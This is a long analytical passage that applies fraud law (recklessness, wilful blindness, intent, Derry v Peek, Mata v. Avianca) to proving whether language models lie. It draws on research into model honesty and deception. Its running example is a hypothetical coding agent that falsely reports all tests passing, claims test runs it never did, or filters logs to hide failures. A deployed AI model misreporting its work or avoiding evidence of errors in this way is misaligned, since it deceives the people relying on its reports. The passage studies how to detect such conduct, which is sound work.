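In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. Leggatt reasoned that a submission was a statement of opinion, so its honesty depended on whether the submitter held that opinion, which is a question of fact for the jury. Jurors might well have inferred from the trading advantage that the rate was not a genuine opinion, but the judge could not tell them they had to. The UK Supreme Court's press summary of *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025) adds that although a bank would normally borrow at the cheapest rate available, picking that rate still meant choosing from a range of legitimate answers.

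The trial judge wrongly treated a motive for misstating an opinion as proof that the submitter had misstated it. The court did not find Hayes honest, and Leggatt thought there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him.

A developer who investigates sycophancy could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent how long a repair will take, adding that she hopes it will be quick, and the agent answers "two days". Without the hint, it answers "three". The hint evidently affected the answer, but if two to four days is a fair range, this doesn't show that the model represented "two" as false. The developer would want to know how far hints can move the estimate. If a stronger hint would get the agent to say "two hours", that would be much better evidence that the model represented its answer as false.

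### Two sworn statements that cannot both be true

Prosecutors can sometimes prove that a witness swore to something false even when they don't know what the truth was. Suppose the programmer tells a federal grand jury that she read the test log before releasing the repair, and later swears at trial that she never opened it. One of the statements must be false. Section 1623(c) of Title 18 of the United States Code allows a prosecutor to charge her without specifying which. It is part of the perjury statute that requires the witness to act "knowingly".

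The rule applies only if the witness made both statements under oath, within the limitation period, and in federal court or grand jury proceedings or proceedings ancillary to them. Both statements must be material, and they must contradict each other so completely that one has to be false. Proving the contradiction is then enough to prove falsity.

A witness who contradicts herself has not necessarily lied, and the section gives her a defence if she believed each statement was true when she made it. She may have confused two logs when she testified before the grand jury, then checked her records and realised her mistake. A jury would probably want to know what could have changed her mind between the two statements. If there was nothing, and the second answer saved her job, the defence would look weak.

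Language models contradict themselves much more readily than witnesses do. A developer can often get a different answer by rewording a question or asking it again. As in court, two incompatible answers prove that at least one is false, but the model may have represented each as true when it gave it. To rule that out, the developer must establish what information the model had both times, and then vary only the model's reason to misstate that information.

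### Information in the model's context

A language model's context is the text it processes when producing an answer: the instructions, the conversation, any files or logs, and its own earlier output. An investigator with a complete copy can show exactly what information the model had when it wrote a false statement, apart from what it learned in training. A court can rarely establish so exactly what a person remembered. The reminders to SuperValu similarly helped show at its trial what information the company had.

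A line in the context may have no effect on a model's answer, just as people receive notices that they never read properly. The investigator can check by copying the conversation up to just before the false statement and asking the copy a plain question. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran checks of this kind on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models with public weights (the numbers set by training). He put a twenty-line equipment log into the context and first asked about a fact from its first line, such as whether a certain valve had gone offline. He then asked questions that required counting, such as whether the log recorded more than four entries in which something was taken offline.

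Looking up a line and counting lines are different abilities, which matters in the billing case. If the agent's log contains the line "9 failed", the agent should be able to report it when asked plainly. If the nine failures are scattered through thousands of lines with no total, the agent might recognise each one when asked about it and still get the total wrong. The investigator therefore has to ask about the exact fact the agent misreported, because an easier question about the same log could make an honest miscount look like a lie.

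### Neutral questions and questions under pressure

Knowledge that a model gained in training is harder to establish, because nobody can read a list of what it learned. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, tests for lying by asking the model about a fact twice. The first question is neutral, and the second comes in a setting that pressures the model to answer differently, such as playing a spokesman for a company with something to hide. The second answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the first. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken but not dishonest. Ren and colleagues reported that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, though the models they tested are now well out of date.

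Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure resembles the rule on contradictory testimony, and it also addresses the defence of honest belief. If the pressure gives the model no new information about the fact, a changed answer is hard to explain as a change of belief. Role-play is still a possible explanation, because a model told to speak for a company may play that part as it would continue a story.

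The comparison also requires that the neutral answer reveal a belief the model still had under pressure. Smolin and Wilder (2026) note in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that MASK assumes a tester can elicit a model's beliefs. Shkolnikov questions whether this assumption holds for retrospective questions, because a question adds new text to the context and the answer reflects the model's state after processing that text. He makes this objection to an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who asked models a hard question and then used the answer to a simpler one as evidence of what the models had believed earlier. The simpler question may only have been easier to answer correctly.

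### A secret that was never there

Shkolnikov tested the objection with a guessing game. He showed each model ten numbered options, instructed it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which it had chosen. A person playing honestly has a number in mind from the start. The models' answers were spread across all ten options.

In a standard language model with fixed weights, the text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next word. The text up to "DONE" was identical in every run, so the internal state was too, and one run could not have held a secret 3 while another held a secret 7. The difference arose only when the model answered the later question and the sampler picked one of the possible numbers.

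Shkolnikov then added the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" to the instructions. The models now assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In a separate test that asked for the option's listed value instead of its number, both models recovered the established choice in all 160 cases.

Questioning recovered the choice all 160 times, but Shkolnikov had written it into the prompt, so the models only had to look it up. The result rules out one alternative explanation of the first game, that the models could not keep or report a secret at all, but it does not show that questioning can recover a belief that appears nowhere in the text.

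He ran a third version, in which the model's own randomly drawn choice became part of the conversation. Its later answers matched that choice about 99% of the time. A model that writes out its reasoning before replying could presumably create a real secret in the same way, by writing the number in text the other player can't see.

Luo and colleagues asked models for their secret number at several points in a guessing game and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov's results also undermine that interpretation, because he found similar drift when no secret existed and almost none when one did. A developer who treated the changing answers as contradictory testimony would have wrongly accused a model of lying, since it had no secret number to lie about.

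Models' explanations of their own choices are no more reliable. When Shkolnikov asked the models why they had chosen an option, they gave reasons that fitted whichever choice was already in the text, though they recovered a true reason when he had supplied one beforehand. So if a developer asks the coding agent why it reported that all the tests had passed, it will probably give a plausible reason, whether or not that reason influenced the report.

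Shkolnikov's objection is weaker for questions about stable facts, because every run of a model uses the same weights, so what it learned in training about the capital of France is there before anyone asks. The objection is strongest for questions about the model's own past, such as "did you know that nine tests had failed?" For these it is better to go back to a copy of the conversation from before the false report and ask how many tests failed. The question still alters the model's state, but the false report cannot influence the answer.

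### One belief behind many answers

A model's answer to a single neutral question may be a fluke. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a model's answers to many questions about the same uncertain fact are consistent with a single belief.

They used three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will score higher on average. For each of 500 cases of each kind, they asked a model for 16 outputs. Three were judgments of probability, and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Most of the decisions came with instructions on how cautious to be. One version gave a probability threshold of 33%, another said that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet at two to one. These three versions pose the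 same decision for someone who weighs only expected gains and losses.

Smolin and Wilder represented the belief as a number z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). They estimated α and β from the model's answers and required β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together the two numbers fix a threshold, the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A larger β makes the switch around it sharper. With a threshold of 20% and a β of 4, to take invented figures, a belief of 30% gives about a 90% chance of "yes".

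Because the equation is very restrictive, its success is informative. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of instruction and subject matter that the researchers had left out when fitting the equation. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less coherent, and many said "yes" only on stronger evidence when the decision was framed as a bet.

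For the best models, the answer to one direct request for a probability also predicted the other outputs over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. This supports using neutral questions in tests like MASK, at least with capable models and similar problems. It doesn't show that an inconsistent answer is a lie, because Smolin and Wilder studied decisions under uncertainty, not deception, and even their best predictions left plenty of ordinary noise unexplained. They also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

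When a legal test depends on what the speaker believed at the moment of speaking, the reasoning a model followed before it spoke matters. In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about a case five separate times and gave a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had followed. Two copies of a model can therefore start from the same facts and reach noticeably different beliefs. Evidence from one copy usually still helped predict another's answers, but evidence from the same line of reasoning was generally better.

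An investigator who tests a fresh copy of the coding agent is a little like a court that asks what another reasonable person would have understood "usual and customary" to mean. The fresh copy may well agree with the agent that wrote the report, but the two may have reasoned differently. If the developer kept the agent's reasoning, the investigator should put it back into the context before asking any questions.

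### False answers that the model ranked lower

When a witness answers "no", a jury can normally assume that she meant to say "no". That assumption is weaker for a language model, because it scores the possible next words and then picks one in a random draw weighted by those scores.

Shkolnikov measured the effect of sampling in the equipment-log test. Before the sampler chose each answer, he recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". Some answers were false even though the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability. In cases where the sampler could produce the false answer, about one response in five was false.

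That condition matters because many samplers discard unlikely words before drawing one. Here the false answer survived in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and it could not appear in the rest. The figure of one in five therefore does not mean that models misreport a fifth of what they read. A developer can also change the rate of apparent lies by changing the sampler's settings, without changing the model.

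Shkolnikov also let an external random selector choose between the two answers. The selector picked the false one about 53% of the time, although the models ranked the true answer higher in most cases. The transcripts therefore contained many false statements that did not result from the models' preferences.

For the coding agent, an investigator with access to the scores could compare how likely "all 214 tests pass" and "nine of 214 tests failed" were at the start of the report. If the true sentence was far more likely, chance becomes a serious explanation for the false one. The sampler may have drawn an unlikely word only once, at the start, because "tests pass" may be the natural way to continue after "All".

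An investigator without the scores can estimate them by running the agent repeatedly. But in the few runs that end with the false sentence, the agent may have reasoned differently beforehand, in a way that made that sentence the most likely one. Shkolnikov's log test cannot rule this out because it used immediate yes-or-no answers. The comparison therefore has to start from the reasoning that actually came before the report.

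If the false sentence ranked first even then, chance is a poor explanation, but the agent may simply have got the question wrong, a possibility Shkolnikov notes. He treats whether a model preferred a false answer because it would mislead someone as a separate question, which he examines in a simulated stock-trading case.

### Which kinds of knowledge can be proved

An investigator with the model's weights and a full record of the conversation can prove that the coding agent had the right number and could retrieve it. The log was in the context, and the investigator can test retrieval by running copies of the model from the point just before the report and asking them a range of plain questions. If the copies consistently answer "nine" while the false sentence is still the model's most probable output, misreading and chance both seem unlikely. The evidence is less direct for facts learned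 in training, but consistent answers to many differently worded questions can make it strong.

It is much harder to prove that the agent used the number when it wrote the report. An agent that would have answered "nine" if asked may still have written "all 214 tests pass" because reports usually end that way. People do this too, as when someone who knows a colleague is ill opens an email with "hope you're well". Jurors usually assume that a person knew whatever they could easily have recalled, and for people this is mostly a safe assumption. But a model may be able to retrieve much that doesn't affect a particular sentence it writes. Activation probes, which read a model's internal states, are one attempt to address this problem.

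By questioning the model, an investigator cannot recover a private choice that left no trace in the text, or show that a reason the model gives afterwards is the one that produced the statement. If the developer kept only the final message, the investigator can also establish little about that particular conversation. They can learn how the model generally answers when it is given such a log, but not what this agent had concluded by the time it wrote its report.

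## Recklessness and deliberate ignorance

People often say false things that they neither know to be false nor honestly believe. A seller may vouch for a roof he has never looked at, or a director may leave a report unread because he suspects what is in it. Fraud law treats some of these people like liars, but they are hard to tell apart from people who were merely careless.

### Claiming more confidence, or a better basis

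Under section 526 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which Varsity Tutors summarises, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker (a) knows or believes that the matter is not as he represents it, (b) is less confident in his statement than he states or implies, or (c) knows that he does not have the basis for it that he states or implies. Maine's highest court adopted the *Restatement*'s formulation of fraudulent misrepresentation in 2019, according to the American Law Institute's *State Supreme Courts Adopt Torts 2d Provisions*.

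Clauses (b) and (c) cover the claims a speaker makes about his own certainty and evidence along with a claim about something else. Suppose a surveyor writes "I have inspected the roof and it is certainly sound". If he thinks there is only a two in three chance that the roof is sound, clause (b) applies because he wrote "certainly". If he never inspected the roof, clause (c) applies even though he sincerely believes it is sound.

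Some American courts went further. The Minnesota case of *Schlechter v. Felton* (1916) quotes one treatise as saying that a person who claims to speak from his "own knowledge" cannot escape liability by saying that he relied on trustworthy information, and another, by Thomas Cooley, as saying that even actual belief is immaterial. Williston's *The Law Of Contracts* also cites Cooley, for the rule that deceit covers a speaker who believed his statement but "had no reason for any such belief" and presented it as known fact. That rule is hard to reconcile with *Derry v Peek*, which makes honest belief a defence. Clause (c) is narrower than Cooley's rule because the speaker must know that the basis is missing, so a surveyor who confuses this roof with one he inspected last week is careless but has not committed fraud.

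### The banker who kept quiet

Leaving something out can also be reckless. In late 1968, Sundstrand was negotiating a merger with Standard Kollsman Industries. Henry Meers was a Standard Kollsman director who also brokered the merger, and his investment bank stood to earn $150,000 if it went through. According to Sundstrand's president, Meers agreed that $1.16 a share was a reasonable estimate of Standard Kollsman's 1968 earnings. Standard Kollsman actually lost 15 cents a share. Meers had not mentioned that a fellow director, James Burke, had formally questioned the company's accounting, that an outside accounting firm had supported Burke, or that the board had discussed the matter at some 25 meetings.

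Judge Cummings (1977), in *Sundstrand Corporation v. Sun Chemical Corporation*, adopted another court's definition of recklessness. The conduct must be "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" and must create a danger of misleading buyers or sellers that the defendant knew about, or that was so obvious the defendant must have known. Cummings conceded that this might not be the same as intent "as a matter of general philosophy", but he thought it a proper legal equivalent.

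Meers denied that he had seen the danger. Cummings thought any reasonable man in Meers's position would have seen it, which was enough for that half of the test. But he added that a defendant who genuinely forgot to disclose something is not reckless, even if no sensible person would have forgotten it. Meers could not use this excuse because he had attended a board meeting a week before Sundstrand signed an agreement to buy shares. At that meeting, Burke asked whether anyone had told Sundstrand about the reports, and the company's president said no. Cummings concluded that Meers must have consciously decided to stay silent.

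An investigator could apply the first half of this test to the coding agent fairly easily, since a false claim about 214 tests might obviously mislead a programmer. The second half is much harder to apply because silence alone doesn't show whether someone forgot to speak or chose not to, and investigators will rarely have evidence about an agent as useful as that board meeting.

### Wilful blindness

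Deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness, requires more than recklessness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), Pentalpha had copied a rival's deep fryer, which was protected by an American patent, and supplied the copies for sale in the United States. Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many American patents and knew that overseas models, like the one Pentalpha copied, usually carry no American patent markings. After copying the fryer, Pentalpha hired an attorney to advise whether it could sell the product, but didn't tell him that it was a copy.

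The U.S. Supreme Court held that deliberate ignorance requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A reckless person, by contrast, merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of one but did not. The appeals court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, and the justices rejected that test as too loose. They still upheld the verdict, mainly because they could think of no reason for withholding information from the attorney except to prepare an excuse.

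Justice Kennedy, dissenting, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can see a high probability that something is true and still conclude that it isn't. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, since a jury may treat efforts to avoid confirming a fact as evidence that the defendant already knew it. On his view, Sham's silence would be evidence of what Sham believed, not a separate kind of guilt. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the majority's rule could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

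### The lawyers who cited invented cases

A similar test decided *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known court case about false statements from a chatbot. In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline over a knee injury, filed a document citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had researched and written the document, and his colleague Peter LoDuca had signed it under penalty of perjury. Because Judge Castel considered sanctions on his own initiative, he had to find subjective bad faith rather than just unreasonable conduct.

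Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". But he had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese*, without finding it. Avianca's lawyers then wrote that they could not locate most of the citations, and Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz understood from the order that the court had also looked for the cases without success. In April, Schwartz and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, without mentioning ChatGPT or Schwartz's failed search. They did not admit what had happened until late May. Castel wrote that sloppy research would merely have been unreasonable, but that Schwartz knew facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* and another case did not exist, and consciously avoided confirming it.

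LoDuca had read the March document for style and had not looked at any of the cases it cited. In April he signed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared and brought to his office, again without asking any questions. Judge Castel reasoned that an inadequate inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that making no inquiry at all supports a finding of bad faith. He also had false statements to rely on, since LoDuca had lied about being on vacation to get more time and Schwartz had falsely described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

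It isn't clear that LoDuca's conduct would count as "deliberate actions" under *Global-Tech*, because leaving a document unread is less active than hiding a fact from one's own attorney. Castel used a test from earlier appeals-court decisions, which is whether the person was aware of a high probability that a fact was true and consciously avoided confirming it. Anyone who actually believed the fact was false does not meet that test, which partly answers Kennedy's objection.

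ChatGPT also made a false claim about the basis for what it said. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, it answered that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Castel had no reason to decide what state of mind, if any, lay behind this answer. Schwartz later said the program responded "without regard for the truth", which is close to a definition of recklessness, but he had an obvious interest in blaming it.

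### Stated confidence, internal confidence and accuracy

Clause (b) suggests a way to examine such claims, because it compares the confidence a speaker conveys with the confidence he has. For a model, this requires knowing its stated confidence, its internally measured confidence, and how often its answers at that level of stated confidence are correct. Internally measured confidence is estimated from evidence other than the claim itself, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer, how often it gives the same answer when asked again, or the output of a classifier that reads its internal states.

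In two invented cases, a model answers a thousand questions and states 95% confidence each time:

| Case | Stated | Measured internally | Correct | Stated minus internal | Internal minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 60% | 1 point | 34 points |
| B | 95% | 60% | 58% | 35 points | 2 points |

A user would find the two models about equally unreliable. The usual calibration test, which compares stated confidence with accuracy, would show a gap of 35 points in case A and 37 in case B. But the model in case A conveys the confidence it has, which is misplaced. A human speaker in that position would be honest but possibly negligent. In case B, the internal measure is nearly right but the model's statement doesn't match it, which is the situation clause (b) describes.

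The remedies also differ. In case A, the developer has to improve the model's estimate of its own reliability, while in case B the estimate is already good and the developer has to make the model's statements match it.

The analysis depends on whether the internal measure captures confidence. In case B the measure predicts accuracy, which is some reason to trust it. In case A it predicts accuracy badly, so the investigator can't tell whether the model is sincerely overconfident or the measure is faulty. The measure may, for example, be picking up how familiar a phrase is. The investigator could check whether answers with higher internal scores are at least correct more often, and whether the score predicts the model's other choices. Given Smolin and Wilder's results with capable models, a neutral request for a probability may be a reasonable second measure.

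The gap also has to appear across many answers, since a single "95%" may be a chance result of sampling. Most statements contain no percentage, but clause (b) also covers confidence that a speaker implies, so someone has to decide how sure a flat sentence such as "the tax rate changed in March" sounds to readers. A model that was 60% confident and wrote "I think" would probably not fall under clause (b).

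### A check that never happened

Clause (c) is easier to apply to agents, because their actions leave records. In a variant of the billing case, the agent repairs the software, never runs the tests, and writes "I ran the test suite and all 214 tests pass". The list of commands shows that the stated basis does not exist. Proving this does not require measuring the agent's confidence in the repair, which might be high and even justified. If all 214 tests would have passed, the programmer has suffered no loss, but the claim to have run them is still false.

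The remaining question is whether the agent knew that it had not run the tests. Long tasks often produce more text than a model can use at once, so software may replace the early part with a summary, and a summary that says "tests done" would mislead the agent. Or a second agent may have reported running the tests. The first agent would then have information that it believed trustworthy, and its fault would be writing "I ran" instead of "the other agent reports". The speaker in *Schlechter* who claims his own knowledge is in the same position. These excuses fail if the full command list was in the agent's context and a copy of the agent, asked neutrally at that point, answers that no tests have run.

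The shorter message "all 214 tests pass" implies the same basis, since a reader will assume that such an exact figure came from a test run. Clause (c) covers implied bases, so leaving out "I ran" would not help a human contractor much.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer those it has not learned. Their analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

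Later training ought to teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge their models by tests that discourage it. Most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score from answering is then

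p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 of a point on average by answering.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its now-superseded models on a test of short factual questions. One declined to answer 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The other declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers puts the first model slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

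A student who guesses in an examination deceives nobody, because the examiner knows that the marking scheme rewards guessing, but a programmer who receives the same guess as a flat statement has no such warning. Kalai and colleagues give an innocent explanation of how a model came to guess, but this does not settle whether a particular guess is reckless. The test in clause (b) is whether the speaker had the confidence he conveyed, and a salesman would have a weak defence if he argued only that his employer had trained him to sound certain.

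### Measuring indifference to truth

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure indifference directly. They drew on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. Their index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between a model's measured belief that a statement is true and whether the model asserts it. The index is near 0 for an honest speaker, who asserts what it believes (r near 1), and also for a liar who always asserts the opposite (r near −1). It is near 1 when assertions have nothing to do with beliefs.

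In one set of tests, a model acted as a shopping assistant and described products whose features were good, bad or unknown. Training on human approval, which most chatbots undergo, raised the index and made the assistant more likely to praise bad or unknown features. Prompting models to reason before answering increased some kinds of misleading statement, including true statements selected to give a false impression.

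The result is good evidence that training for approval can weaken the connection between what a model represents and what it asserts. But the index is less good at distinguishing indifference from ordinary commercial fraud. A dishonest salesman praises every product, telling the truth about the good ones and lying about the bad. His assertions hardly vary with his beliefs, so he would score as indifferent. A poor measure of belief would also raise the index. Under *Derry*, a falsehood told knowingly and one told without caring whether it is true are both fraud, so the distinction might not matter to a claimant, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to know whether the model was suppressing bad news.

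### Whether a signal amounts to awareness

Someone could accept all these measurements and still deny that a model is ever aware of a risk. A barometer registers falling pressure without expecting a storm. If a classifier can extract "60% likely to be correct" from a model's internal numbers, the information exists, but perhaps only in the sense that an engineer can find it.

The objection is strongest against *Global-Tech*, which requires the defendant to believe there is a high probability that the fact exists. It also has some force against clause (b), which assumes that the speaker has some degree of confidence. It matters less to the first half of the *Sundstrand* test, under which an obvious danger is enough. But the second half excuses a defendant to whom the information never occurred, and a signal that plays no part in a model's behaviour resembles an unread report in a company's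 files.

An investigator can at least test whether the signal affects the model's behaviour. The first step is to see whether the model checks its work more often, hedges more, or turns down a bet on its answer when the signal indicates a likely error. If it does, the investigator could alter the signal inside the model and see whether this behaviour changes. A model that runs extra checks whenever the signal indicates a likely error, and then omits the doubt from its report to the user, is using the information much as a person uses awareness of a risk. Cummings equates recklessness with intent for legal purposes, which suggests that a court might not insist on settling the separate question of whether the model also experiences doubt. If the signal affects nothing the model does, the objection succeeds, and the investigator should not call the statement reckless in the subjective sense.

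### Avoidance in an agent's actions

Deliberate ignorance should show in what an agent does, as it did in Sham's dealings with his attorney. For example, the coding agent might start the tests, see the first one fail, and stop the run. It might then restart them with a command that displays only lines containing "passed", and report success. Or it might ask a second agent to review the repair and send every file except the one it had trouble with. In both cases the agent had a warning and then acted in a way that kept the answer out of its context.

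Programmers often have good reasons to filter long logs, and agents have learned from programmers. The investigator therefore needs to compare runs that differ only in whether the agent saw a warning, such as a failed first test. Suppose the agent filters out the failures in 4 of 100 runs where the first test passes and in 45 of 100 where it fails. Habit would not explain that difference. The agent may still be debugging clumsily, but then it would usually return to the full log before reporting. It would be more suspicious if the agent read the full log whenever no one would receive the report, and filtered it only when a user was waiting for good news.

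The time or effort a check takes is another innocent explanation for skipping it. An agent told to save time may skip an hour-long test run, but that shows at most indifference, which the Supreme Court held insufficient in *Global-Tech*. Avoidance is a better explanation when the agent could easily have looked, and better still when it made an effort not to look, for example by writing a special filter when the standard command would have printed the total.

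## Proving that the falsehood was meant to mislead

A person can say something they know is false without wanting anyone to believe it, as when a teacher writes a wrong answer on the board for the class to correct. Proving deceit therefore requires proving what the speaker intended as well as what they knew. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) draw on a study by Kneer to describe how people without legal training understand deception. On this understanding, a deceiver presents something false as fact, knows it is false, and intends the listener to believe it. Kneer's participants were willing to say that algorithms deceive, although Kneer considered the intent element problematic.

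In the civil wrong of deceit, the speaker must intend the recipient to act on the statement. People usually act on a statement because they believe it, but an automated system can act on one without anyone believing it. Suppose a company's software releases any code fix whose report contains the words "all tests pass". A coding agent could falsely write those words to trigger the release without aiming to mislead anyone, because no person reads the report.

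### Purpose, knowledge and motive

Ashton quotes definitions of the two most serious mental states, purpose and knowledge, from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have adapted. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is "aware that it is practically certain" to follow from his conduct. Ashton illustrates the difference with a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder.

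Someone who brings about one result in order to achieve another intends both. In a 1960 English case that Ashton cites, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his motive, meaning his reason for wanting that result, was to expose corruption. Similarly, an employee who lies to an auditor to save her colleagues' jobs intends to mislead the auditor.

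Suppose the coding agent falsely reports that all 214 tests pass because it can finish its task only by reporting success. If the programmer has to approve the work, the agent purposely causes the programmer's false belief as a means of finishing. If software closes the task automatically and the programmer reads the message later, the false belief is a side effect, which the agent causes knowingly at most. Tort law often treats the two alike. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) notes that a defendant can count as intending a harm if he knew with substantial certainty that it would follow. The difference matters more to the developer, who could probably prevent the side effect by changing the rule for closing tasks.

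Motive can be evidence of intent, though it isn't an element of deceit. American courts have worked out in some detail how much it proves in securities fraud cases. Under a 1995 statute, shareholders who sue for fraud must allege facts that support a strong inference of scienter, usually before they have seen the company's internal documents. The federal appeals court in New York has long let them do this by showing motive and opportunity, meaning that the defendants stood to gain from the lie and were in a position to tell it. The typical example is executives who sold an unusual number of their own shares just before bad news came out. Wanting a high share price or a bonus isn't enough, because honest executives want those things too. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that personal gain may weigh heavily but that a complaint can succeed without alleging a motive.

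The limit on general motives is useful for judging models. Training that rewarded user approval does little to explain why an agent made a particular false statement, because the same reward applied to its true statements. An incentive specific to the false statement, such as a task that closes only when the agent reports success, is better evidence that the agent lied. A developer must still show that the incentive influenced the agent.

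### If the outcome were guaranteed

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of purpose that can be applied to software. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Because the definition covers purpose but not knowledge, a prosecutor could still say that Bob destroyed the car knowingly.

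Ward and colleagues refine the definition in two ways. First, it allows several outcomes to be guaranteed together, but only the smallest set that makes the alternative just as good. This covers someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and get a tax deduction, when no single reason would have been enough. Second, it limits the guarantee to circumstances in which the action made a difference. If the programmer was going to accept the repair without reading the report, the agent did not intentionally cause the programmer to accept it.

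In the notation, π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and π̂ is another policy it could have followed. U stands for utility, a number for how good a result is for the agent, and E for the average over the situations that might arise. Y is a set of outcomes and W the set of situations in which they are guaranteed. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

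E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU(Y_π|W)],

and if no smaller Y or W would do. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the situations W, the outcomes in Y still turned out as they do under π.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that acceptance of the repair is worth 10 to the coding agent and an accurate report is worth 1. The false report gets the repair accepted and scores 10, while the true report gets it rejected and scores 1. If the repair were going to be accepted either way, the true report would score 11, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the false one. The agent therefore intended the false report to cause the acceptance.

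Suppose instead that the agent gets 10 points for ending with the customary line about passing tests, 1 for accuracy and none for acceptance. Even if acceptance were guaranteed, the true report would score 1 and the false one 10, so the agent would still write the false one. It therefore did not write the false report to get the repair accepted.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition of deception that Ward and others built on this account of intention. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

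- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

The definition of belief also depends on behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ was true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ was false. If D is its actual decision, and D_φ and D_¬φ are the decisions it would make after observing that φ was true or false, respectively, then it believes φ when D = D_φ and D_φ ≠ D_¬φ.

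Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. The attacker can't see which, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender scores 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its strength, which means standing its ground if strong and retreating if weak. A weak defender that stands its ground scores 2, because the attacker believes it is strong and doesn't attack. If it retreated, the attacker would attack and it would score 1. If it were sure of avoiding an attack either way, it would retreat and score 3, which shows that it stands its ground in order to prevent the attack. The attacker falsely believes that the defender is strong, and the defender does not share that belief, so this is deception.

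The last condition requires only that S does not believe φ, not that it believes φ is false. A coding agent that writes "all 214 tests pass" whatever the log contains would meet it. The condition is close to the test of honest belief in *Derry v Peek*. An investigator who suspects strategic deception also needs evidence that the model represented the nine failures.

### Running the test on a coding agent

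Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. The investigator guarantees the outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. If Γ(M) is the policy the agent adopts in situation M, the condition is

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y_π guaranteed in W),

again with the smallest Y and W. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best available policy and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, came close enough for the test to be useful.

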